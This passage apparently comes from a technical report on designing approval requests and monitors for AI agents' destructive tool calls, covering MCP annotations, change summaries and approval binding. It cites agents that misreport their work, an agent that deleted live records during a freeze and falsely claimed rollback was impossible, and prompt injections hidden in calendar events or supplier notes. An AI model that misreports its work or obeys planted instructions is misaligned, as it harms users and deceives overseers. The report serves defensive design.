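A tool that deletes a numbered note from a private notebook is destructive but not open-world. It is also idempotent, because deleting note 12 a second time changes nothing further. The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no annotations counts as destructive and open-world.

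HTTP, the standard for requests to websites, set a precedent for these labels. It classes some types of request as "safe", meaning they shouldn't change anything on the site. One of these is GET, which fetches a page. A browser can therefore reload an ordinary page without asking, but it warns the user before submitting a form twice. HTTP can't enforce this rule. If a site uses ordinary links to delete photos, a search engine that follows every link could delete them.

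MCP can't enforce its labels either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, requires host applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but doesn't require an approval request. The documentation for MCP's C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns applications never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

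Each host application decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most treat installing a server as enough.

### Whether an untrusted label has any value

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal. He thought the labels would be very useful if a host application could trust them, but he questioned what it could do with labels it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that host applications should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. For example, a malicious server can label a tool "read-only" when it actually deletes files, and a host application that relies on the label will run the tool without requesting approval.

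The blog post argues for keeping the labels. A wrong display title does little harm. A host application can also combine labels with other evidence, for example in a rule that blocks open-world tools once the agent has read private data. Such a rule can be useful even if some labels are wrong.

A "read-only" label could save the user a question, but the host application has to trust it. If the label is false and comes from an unknown server, the worst result is a deletion that nobody approved. A false "destructive" label leads at worst to an unnecessary question. The "destructive" label also adds little for an application that follows the defaults, because an unlabelled tool already counts as destructive.

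Sometimes a host application can enforce the label instead. If it gives a server a read-only database login, the server's tools can't use that login to change the database, whatever their labels.

### How authors use the labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers in MCP's official registry, without calling any of the tools. They included only servers they could reach over the internet, which leaves out those that people have to install and run themselves.

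Tool authors had set the destructive annotation on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those tools were also labelled read-only, which makes the annotation meaningless. It applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and authors had marked just 3.1% as destructive. The share of tools that can destroy something may be higher, because unlabelled tools count as destructive by default and the census did not check what any tool does.

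One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four annotations on each of them. Without that publisher, the share of tools with no annotations rises from 26.0% to 47.2%, while the share marked destructive barely changes, at 3.2%. Even MCP's example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, as the contributor olaservo explained in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026).

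### When descriptions and code disagree

A trusted author can also make mistakes, or change the code and forget to update the description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for mismatches between written descriptions and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They didn't check the four annotations. Their program gathered the code behind each tool and asked a language model both whether the description matched the code and whether it didn't. If the answers conflicted, the model reviewed the reasons for both and chose between them.

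The program found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common problem, at 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Another 24.8% mainly involved side effects that the description left out. For example:

- A tool described as converting a "local PDF file" uploaded the file to an outside service.
- A tool for saving generated code also changed the file's permissions.
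- A tool that placed orders on an exchange promised to ask for the user's approval first, but its code placed the order immediately.

An approval request that repeated these descriptions would mislead the user. In the last case, a host application might not even ask for approval because it would rely on the server to do so.

The true number of mismatches is probably higher than reported. Shi and colleagues checked 200 reported mismatches and 200 reported matches by hand. Eight of the reported mismatches were false alarms, and five of the reported matches were really mismatches. Recall on this sample was 97%, but in the full data, reported matches were about eight times as common as reported mismatches. At the same error rates, the program would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full data, and its recall would be roughly 83%.

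### What happens before a destructive call

An MCP server can ask the user to confirm a call by sending a question through the host application. MCP calls this elicitation, and it works only if the host application can show the question.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of both servers and host applications. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 server projects, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side (95% confidence interval: 82–95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. Most of the tools that do have a confirmation require an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can supply without asking anyone.

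The researchers also traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were toolkits that developers use to build their own. All the toolkits and 16 of the applications, 32 hosts in total, had no approval step. A destructive label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, because they either asked for approval even for ordinary calls or never asked. The exceptions were Codex's command-line tool, which uses the labels to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model.

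A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default because its author expects host applications to control destructive calls. A database server asks before it deletes a database, but goes ahead if the host application can't show the question. By default, the host applications Cline and LibreChat don't show such questions or ask their own, so an agent using the database server through either one could delete a database without anyone's approval.

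Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and calculated what would happen under different defaults. They did the same for tools that a keyword-based program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out to be harmless:

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that ask the user |
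|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run if its server can't ask | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Showing servers' questions to users would help little because so few servers send any. Asking users about any tool that lacks a safe label would help far more, mainly because it would cover unlabelled tools. But users would also have to answer questions about most of the harmless flagged tools, which could habituate them to the questions. There would be fewer of these unnecessary questions if more tool authors labelled their harmless tools correctly.

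The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. That figure is probably too low, because the keyword-based program missed many destructive tools. Including them raises the share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. Yao and colleagues assumed that server authors were honest, so the calculation does not cover deliberately false labels.

The percentages count pairs of tools and applications, not calls, so a little-used application counts as much as a popular one. They also exclude products whose source code isn't public. When the researchers used documentation to add seven such products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the current share of unapproved pairs fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

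### Labels for a single call

Suppose a server has one tool, `manage_files`, that can read or delete files depending on its arguments. Its author has to label it destructive because some calls delete files, so a cautious host application will ask for approval before every read.

SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes a solution. (SamMorrowDrums is the username of Sam Morrow, who works at GitHub, and an SEP is a formal proposal to change MCP.) Before calling a tool, the host application would send the server the tool's name and the arguments the agent intends to use, in a request named `tools/resolve`. The server would return the tool's definition with labels for those arguments:

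```
manage_files                    destructive
manage_files(action="read")     read-only
manage_files(action="delete")   destructive
```

One model for this is HTTP's OPTIONS request, which a browser can send to find out what a server allows before sending the real request. The ordinary labels would still describe the worst case, so a host application could skip the extra step if it wasn't going to ask the user anyway. One reviewer liked the idea but asked what should happen if the new definition required different arguments from those the agent had just supplied.

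MCP has not adopted the proposal. It became a draft in February 2026 and was still one in April, according to MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The proposal is not in MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and MCP usually requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release.

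Labels for a single call would remove many unnecessary questions, but they would still be yes or no, so deleting one file would get the same label as deleting 340. An ordinary label can't include the number because it depends on which folder the agent names and what is in it at that moment. With `tools/resolve`, the server could count the files and write "deletes 340 files" in the description it returns, but the proposal does not require this, and the host application would have to trust the server's count.

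MCP's annotations omit other facts that an approver needs. Trofimov and Novikov point out that no annotation shows whether someone can undo or preview an action. In their example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent over budget. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. No label on either tool could have shown the combined cost.

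Combinations of harmless-looking tools can also leak data. The Model Context Protocol post describes an attack that researchers demonstrated with a calendar tool and a tool for running code. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a calendar event, and an agent that follows them can read private data and send it to the attacker. A label on the calendar tool can't show this risk, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has. GitHub and OpenAI employees have drafted a proposal for labels that mark private data and untrusted content, so that a host application could recognise such combinations.

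### Having a model infer the labels

The word "destructive" is also ambiguous. The blog post advises tool authors to label a tool non-destructive if it only adds something. An author could reasonably give that label to a tool that sends email, because it adds a message and deletes nothing, but Yao and colleagues would count the same tool as destructive.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four plainer categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The last category includes tools that MCP would correctly label read-only, such as one that reads bank transactions. A later section describes how people in Yan's study used rules based on these categories.

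Yan also built a program that doesn't need tool authors to supply labels. A language model reads a tool's name, description and list of arguments, then infers what kinds of action the tool can take, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools, and the same main label for 90.0%. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on a typical selection.

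To test the practical effect of these errors, Yan simulated a rule that blocked one type of action completely. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence cut the share wrongly let through to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

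This method doesn't rely on the author's annotations, but it still relies on their description. The model would probably label the PDF tool that secretly uploaded files as a local conversion. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to protect users by itself.

Yan's program labels each tool once, before it sees the arguments of any call, so it can't count files either. The table shows what each kind of label would contribute to an approval request for four invented calls, assuming that the labels are correct:

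| Call | MCP label | Yan's category | What the approver still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_files(path="reports/old")` | Destructive | Deletes something | 340 files, 12 of which exist nowhere else |
| `send_email(to="all-staff")` | Open-world, perhaps destructive | Sends information | 1,140 recipients, 35 of them outside the company |
| `create_payout(amount=250000)` | Open-world, perhaps destructive | Spends money | $2,500.00, and the name of the supplier |
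| `read_transactions(months=12)` | Read-only | Accesses private information | Which account, and where the agent could send the data |

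## Summarising and ranking many predicted changes

A plan can contain hundreds of changes. Suppose a library asks an agent to tag its cloud resources with the department that pays for each one. The agent's plan also tidies up some other settings and has 412 changes in total. Of these, 398 edit tags, 11 alter capacity (a server's memory or processors) and 3 delete resources, including a storage bucket that holds 61,000 scanned letters.

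An approval request that printed the whole plan would include that deletion, but few people would find it. A program can shorten the list in four steps:

1. Set aside changes with no practical effect. Here, 30 of the tag edits remove a tag that the cloud provider automatically puts back.
2. Group identical changes. Another 366 edits add the same department tag.
3. Rank the rest.
4. Give every irreversible change its own line, along with any change that the program can't confirm is reversible.

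The result has eight lines:

| Number of changes | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes the bucket `letters`, which holds 61,000 scans; a second copy probably exists |
| 1 | Deletes the test server `search-test` and its disk |
| 1 | Deletes the message queue `old-alerts`, which is empty |
| 1 | Halves the memory of the live catalogue database |
| 2 | Stops daily backups of the loans and members databases |
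| 10 | Halves the processors of ten test servers |
| 366 | Adds the department tag |
| 30 | Removes a tag that the provider will put back |
| **412** | **Total** |

The two backup changes are also tag edits. The library's backup program copies only databases whose `backup` tag is "daily", and the agent changed two of those tags to "none". Grouping all 398 tag edits together would have hidden these two. A summarising program should group changes only if they affect the same setting on the same type of resource, with the same old and new values, and it should group changes to test and live systems separately.

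HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that Terraform lists some changes because a value is known only after apply, and that some of these changes never happen. A program can't tell in advance which ones will happen, so when it filters the list, it should group them under "may change" and not remove them.

### Ranking by a score

A simple way to rank changes is to rate each one from 0 to 10 on four factors and add up the ratings with weights:

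```
score = 0.2 × severity + 0.2 × irreversibility
      + 0.3 × people affected + 0.3 × likelihood
```

Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs. A 5% chance gets a rating of 0.5, and a certainty gets 10. In the library's plan, the program has found another bucket with the same file names as `letters`. It estimates a 5% chance that those files are incomplete and that the deletion would destroy the only copies of some letters.

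| Change | Severity | Irreversibility | People affected | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the catalogue database's memory | 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.80 |
| Halve the test servers' processors | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.60 |
| Delete the scanned letters | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.45 |

The possible loss of the letters ranks last, below slower test servers. It has the highest ratings for severity and irreversibility, but the other two ratings lower its total because few people use the letters and the loss is unlikely. In a longer list, readers might never reach it.

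Different weights would change the order. With 0.3 for the first two factors and 0.2 for the others, the letters score 6.3 and move to the top. But someone has to choose the weights before knowing which disaster they will need to catch. The likelihood may also be little more than a guess. If the program can't check whether a second copy is complete, the deletion should move up the list, but a low guess moves it down.

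Sorting changes strictly by irreversibility avoids this trade-off. The program first lists changes that nobody can undo, then those that are hard to undo, then the rest, and uses the score only to sort within each group. The letters then rank above the catalogue regardless of the weights used in the score.

But this ranking also puts a trivial irreversible change above a serious reversible one. Deleting the empty queue would come before slowing down the catalogue for 8,000 readers. This hardly matters with three deletions, but 300 would push the catalogue slowdown off the first page. A request could instead start with two short lists, one of changes that can't be undone and one of the most serious other effects. If the first list is too long to read, the approver can refuse the plan and have the agent split it up.

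### Evidence that order and volume matter

The best evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before adopting them. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the order of those two files for about half of the participants.

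One bug was a condition that overlooked a borderline case. Of the participants who saw it in the first file, 61% found it, compared with 36% of those who saw it in the last. The other bug was a missing instruction. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, more than 70% of participants thought that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

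The number of changes to review also appears to matter. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests (proposed code changes for review) from 182 projects. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%.

Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and a file's position was much more weakly linked to bugs than to comments. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. These are associations, so they don't show that a shorter list would have prevented any bugs.

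Showing changes in a better order may help reviewers. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023) studied a large commercial project and found that sorting files by the size of the change placed problem files better than alphabetical order did. Size would be a poor guide for the library, because deleting a bucket takes one line. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test with 29 expert reviewers in which a different reordering method led to 23% more comments and helped reviewers pick out the files that most needed attention.

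Approvers may behave differently from these reviewers, who were looking for bugs and spent many minutes on the task. Still, listing the most serious changes first has no downside.

### Errors in summaries written by models

A host application could also ask a language model to summarise the plan. Some products already do this. For example, env zero, which sells infrastructure management tools, has a "Summarize" button for plan logs.

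A summary can describe what code or settings usually do and miss an unusual detail. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to programs and checked whether a model's summaries reflected them. When they changed a function to return the last item in a collection instead of the smallest, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3%, so newer models may miss fewer changes.

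Descriptions that agents write for their own pull requests seem more reliable. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a clear mismatch with the code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The true figure is probably higher, because their program found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Among 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22.0% understated the scope of the change, which in an approval request would mean leaving out an effect. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) likewise found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits, but it measured similarity of meaning, and a description can score well while omitting a deletion.

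Agents' reports contain more errors when the work is longer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Reports also mention only about one action in eleven, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

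Mentioning a change may not be enough either. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about an agent's work. It got 92.7% right with the full record, but 52.0% with only the agent's reports. The largest share of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding another brief mention made no detectable difference, but adding specific evidence did. For the library, "adjusts backup settings" would be too vague, because the approver needs to know which two databases will lose their backups.

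In *Input Matters* (2025), models summarised basketball games with up to 69% fewer errors when they received the events as nested, labelled data instead of plain text. Terraform can also produce its plan as labelled data, but nobody knows whether this would reduce errors as much when models summarise infrastructure changes.

### Checking the summary against the full list

The host application should calculate the totals itself and not rely on a model to count. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported an increase from 6 to 14 items on a to-do list, when the directory listing showed 10. Wrong numbers made up only about 3% of the problem claims they classified, far fewer than exaggerated claims of success, but they are the easiest errors to prevent. Terraform's machine-readable output already includes counts of resources to add, change and remove.

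Matching the grand total is not sufficient. A summary could count the deletion of `letters` as a tag edit and still add up to 412. The program should therefore give each change an identifier and run three checks:

- Every identifier in the plan appears on exactly one line of the summary.
- The totals for each type match the plan, so three deletions in the plan mean three in the summary.
- Every irreversible change has its own line.

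If a check fails, the host application should discard the summary and show a plainer list it built without a model. The full list should stay available either way. Caper follows a similar rule by including the number of omitted events in its reports.

These checks can't catch a line that has the right identifier but the wrong explanation, such as "deletes duplicate scans" for a bucket that holds the originals. People may miss such errors too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) found that people judging a summary's accuracy tend to average over its sentences, so one false sentence among several true ones can pass.

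A second model can check each claim against the records. Yang and colleagues built a checker that detected 87% of the false or unsupported claims in agents' reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Because the checker still missed 13%, it can't replace the program's own list.

### When each step looks harmless

Ranking changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Turning off a database's backups is easy to reverse, and deleting a database is recoverable if there is a backup. But if the library approves the first change today and the second after the old backups have expired, the data can't be recovered. The request to delete the database therefore has to mention that backups were turned off.

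In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

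Their solution is a lineage record, which tracks what each file was made from. A program outside the agent's control records what each tool call really reads and writes, and never uses the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the file inherits the history of everything that went into it:

```
history(new file) includes history(input 1) + history(input 2) + ...
```

In the example, the record links `report.csv` to the raw rows. If the agent copied `report.csv` into `final.csv`, the new file would inherit that link, so renaming or copying doesn't erase the history. The approval request can then show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor.

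The rule is deliberately cautious because it assumes that any input might have ended up in the output. Even a file containing only the total, which the user allowed, would have the raw rows in its history. So the monitor must check how the agent produced the file as well as where the data came from. It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's rules and 120 matching points where it was not. The monitor flagged 107 violations and raised 5 false alarms, so its precision was 95.5%. It missed 7 violations and returned "unknown" for 6, so its recall was 89.2% if the unknowns are counted as misses.

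Recall was lower for violations that depended on earlier steps, and removing parts of the monitor lowered it further:

| Version of the monitor | Recall for violations that depend on earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% |
| Without lineage links | 60.0% |
| Without comparison to the user's rules | 37.5% |
| Without any memory of earlier steps | 20.0% |

The lineage links therefore account for about a quarter of the violations in this test. The comparison with the user's rules matters even more. Without it, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15, because a general warning about sensitive data can't distinguish what this user allowed from what they forbade.

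The test cases were five scripted variants of each of 24 scenarios, so they are less varied than 120 unrelated cases would be. Half of the cases were violations, which makes the measured precision higher than it would be in ordinary use. If only 10 of 1,000 requests broke a rule, the monitor would, at the same error rates, catch about 9 of them and raise about 41 false alarms.

The monitor also needs a complete record, which real tools may not provide. When the researchers withheld part of the record, recall for violations that depend on earlier steps fell to 63.8%. If the agent had sent the raw rows through an outside service that keeps no accessible record, the approval request should read "The source of `report.csv` is unknown", even if every recorded step looks harmless.

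## Writing the approval request and tying it to what runs

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 products that ask people to approve an agent's actions. Most ask about one command or call at a time. A host application that has worked out an action's effects can write a better request, but it also has to make sure the action it described is the one that runs.

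### Six fields

Here are two invented calls. An architecture firm's agent wants to run the first, and a theatre's agent wants to run the second:

```
rm drafts/2025-*
send_email(to="friday-bookers", template="new-start-time")
```

A good request has six fields, in the order shown here:

| Field | File deletion | Bulk email |
|---|---|---|
| What you asked for | "Delete last year's draft floor plans." | "Tell everyone coming this Friday that we start at 8, not 7." |
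| What will change | Deletes 12 files from the shared folder `drafts`, including `2025-harbour-hall.dwg` | Sends "Friday's show now starts at 8 pm" to 1,904 people: 402 with tickets for this Friday and 1,502 with tickets for later Fridays |
| Who outside is affected | Nobody outside the firm; four colleagues use the folder | All 1,904 are customers |
| Can you undo it? | Yes, from last night's backup, until 4 January; the backup does not include today's edits | No; you can only send a correction |
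| What is unknown | Whether other documents link to these files | Whether the 11 ticket agencies on the list will forward the email |
| Exact call | `rm drafts/2025-*` | `send_email(to="friday-bookers", template="new-start-time")` |

The theatre's list includes the 402 people the user meant and 1,502 others, who would get the wrong time for their show. The name `friday-bookers` hides this mistake, but the first two fields reveal it. The host application should copy the user's sentence word for word, because a paraphrase by the agent, such as "notify Friday customers", would fit the wrong list.

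The undo field has to describe the route the agent is using, because a deletion that users can reverse in a dashboard may be immediate through an API, as in the PocketOS case. The "unknown" field should include anything the program didn't check.

### How far to follow the results

Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage volume that holds an online shop's customer database. "Deletes a volume", "removes the customer database" and "takes the shop offline" could all accurately describe this act.

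In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discusses a man who moves his arm to pump water into a house. The water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that asking "Why?" repeatedly puts many of these descriptions in order. He moves his arm because he is pumping water, and he pumps because he is refilling the house's supply.

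An approver needs to know an action's unintended effects as well as its intended ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives Donald Davidson's example of a person who flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Asking "Why?" leads only to the intended results, so the program should also work out what each result would cause in turn.

The psychologists Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984), in *The Emergence of Action*, offer a simple test for ordering descriptions. One description is at a higher level than another if it makes sense to say that someone does the first by doing the second. The agent takes the shop offline by removing the database, and removes the database by deleting the volume. The higher descriptions are more useful to the shop's owner, but they need more evidence:

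| Description | Evidence it needs | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a volume | The call and the provider's documentation | The provider may keep the volume for a while before erasing it |
| Removes the customer database | A lookup of what is on the volume, whether it is the live version, and what happens to its backups | Another copy may exist |
| Takes the shop offline | A map of what uses the database, and a check for a standby copy | The shop may switch to the standby copy and stay online |

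In the PocketOS case, the call alone contained enough information for only the first description. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours, a figure no program could have read from the call or from Railway's records.

The description should be high-level enough for the user to compare it with the task. Someone who asked for a login fix may not know what a volume is, but will know that the fix shouldn't remove the customer database. Beyond that level, the program should describe only effects it has evidence for, and use weaker verbs where the evidence is weaker. For example, it could write, "Removes the live customer database, which holds 48,000 accounts, by deleting volume `vol-7f3`. The shop uses this database and may go offline." An even more general description, such as "harms the business", would fit almost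 any mistake and wouldn't help anyone decide.

### Design guidance

Hossain and colleagues, who studied the agent that sent raw invoice rows to an auditor, built an approval screen on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The user's restriction, "summary totals only", appears first, word for word.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a program that records the agent's calls, and the system checks again if the arguments change after the review.
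3. Combine the consequence. A statement just above the buttons connects the pending action with earlier steps. It begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and then explains that approval would send this file to the auditor.
4. Keep each claim checkable. The reader can open the recorded events behind the statement, and missing evidence appears as a gap.

The reader has to compare the transfer with the restriction at the top of the screen and decide whether it is a violation, because the statement doesn't label it as one.

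Microsoft's guideline *Pattern 16A* recommends showing people the consequences of an action before they take it. The description or preview should be as specific as possible and make clear whether the action affects one user or everyone. Severe consequences justify stopping the user with a dialog, while minor ones need only an indicator on the screen. The guideline is mainly about feedback that changes an AI system's later behaviour, but the advice also suits agents' actions.

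Cloudscape is AWS's collection of interface designs. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025) deals directly with agents. It advises designers to explain whether users can reverse a change, what happens if something goes wrong, and any long-term effects. It also matches the effort of approving to the risk:

- For routine calls, the user chooses whether to allow the tool once, for the current conversation or always.
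- For a single consequential action, the user approves or rejects it. The sample request for a software release includes the sentence "You can roll back to the current version for 24 hours."
- For an irreversible action on one resource, the user also has to type a confirmation. If the action affects several resources, a warning lists them instead.

The sample request for deleting three databases includes their names, a warning that their automated backups will also be deleted, and a note that other services still refer to two of them. The guidance also rules out preselecting the approve button for a risky action, because a stray key press could then confirm it.

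The sample for `npm test`, one of the routine calls, is less convincing. It reads "No files are modified and nothing is published," but `npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings file defines as its test, much as `make clean` runs whatever is in the Makefile. A host application would have to inspect that code or run it in a sandbox before stating that no files would change.

### Why the agent should not write the description

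An agent can easily write the description itself, but its own action is under review. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-attestation" for cases where an agent defines the permitted effects from its own call or reports the actual effects. In the paper's system, EffectMatch, the user or application defines the permitted effects, the database's records supply the actual effects, and a separate program compares them.

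An agent can be wrong about any field in the approval request. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, a service for building software. During a freeze on changes, an agent erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

An attacker can also influence what an agent writes. In the invoice example, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw rows. The same instructions could tell it to describe the file as "summary totals".

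The agent's reason for an action can still help the approver, and the agent may be the only source for it. The host application can show it under a separate heading, such as "The agent's explanation (not checked)". Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary from the system could make people rely on it too much, so they link each claim to its evidence.

### Loaded wording

Wording can push a reader towards a decision that the facts don't support. Here are three ways to describe the deletion of the 12 draft floor plans:

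| Tone | Wording |
|---|---|
| Soothing | "Tidies up some old drafts" |
| Alarming | "WARNING: permanently wipes shared company files!" |
| Plain | "Deletes 12 draft floor plans from 2025. Last night's backup has copies of all 12." |

"Tidies up" hides the deletion, and "some" leaves out the number. "Permanently" is false while the backup exists, and "shared company files" is too broad to distinguish contracts from a lunch menu.

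A host application can avoid most of this by always using the same verb for the same effect, giving numbers, and leaving out words such as "just", "safely" and "routine". Cloudscape Design System rules out exclamation points and recommends naming the consequence in the title of a request for an irreversible action. The design of the request can also mislead people even when every word is accurate, as a flashing red banner above the plain version would.

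An experiment by Wegner and colleagues suggests why technical requests may be especially open to this kind of influence. They asked 61 students to list either the details of going to college, such as reading textbooks, or its results. The students then read an invented news article claiming either that college improves people's sex lives or that it worsens them. Those who had listed details were more likely to believe the article they read. Someone who has just read a line of paths and options might similarly accept a label such as "routine clean-up". But the students were judging an article, not approving an action, so the experiment is only a reason for caution.

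### Tying the approval to the action

In current products, the action a person approves can differ from the one that runs, and a log may not show the difference afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design saves the evidence that the reviewer saw, along with a fingerprint of the approved item. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the string. Before the action runs, another program recalculates the fingerprint and refuses to continue if it has changed. That program must hold the only password or key for the action, since an agent with its own copy could bypass the check. They tested the design by replaying records of 271,035 past cases, which showed that it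 is feasible but not how well it works in a live system.

The UT Austin slides give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The fingerprint covers the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and the questions. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes, and the program never treats a missing answer as permission. Just before publishing, the program checks that the quiz is still unpublished, that nobody has attempted it, and that the recipient is the same. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request.

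*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name and arguments when it asks for approval and later runs that saved copy, so the agent can't alter them while the person decides. *Agenra* (2026) describes a one-use permit for an exact call. The permit is used up even if the tool fails, so a second attempt needs a new approval. This is sensible because a failed call may already have changed something.

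None of these checks on the call's text can detect a change in the surrounding system. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid and then blocks the supplier. The approval is now out of date even though the call hasn't changed.

Version checks can catch this. A database can give each record a version number that rises with every change, and allow the update only if that number still matches the version the reviewer saw. Checking only the invoice's version number would miss the problem, because the block changes the supplier's record. The host application has to check every record the description is based on.

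Terraform has a similar check for saved plans. Its state file has a serial number that rises with each new version, and an identifier called the lineage. According to the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform stores both in the plan and applies the plan only if both exactly match the latest state. In another thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan became stale as soon as Terraform started applying it and stayed stale after the run stopped. A run that fails partway would then need a new plan, which needs its own approval.

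This check covers only Terraform's own records. If customers place 10,000 more orders in a database that the plan will delete, the serial number stays the same and Terraform will still accept the plan, so the host application has to count the orders again.

EffectMatch adds a check after the action runs but before its effects become permanent. It makes the approved change inside a database transaction and compares the result with the approved effects. If a trigger has also inserted a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch undoes both changes. If it can't confirm that it has detected every change, it labels the result "indeterminate" and stops later steps from continuing automatically. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed all the correct changes and none of the incorrect ones.

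### When 12 files become 47

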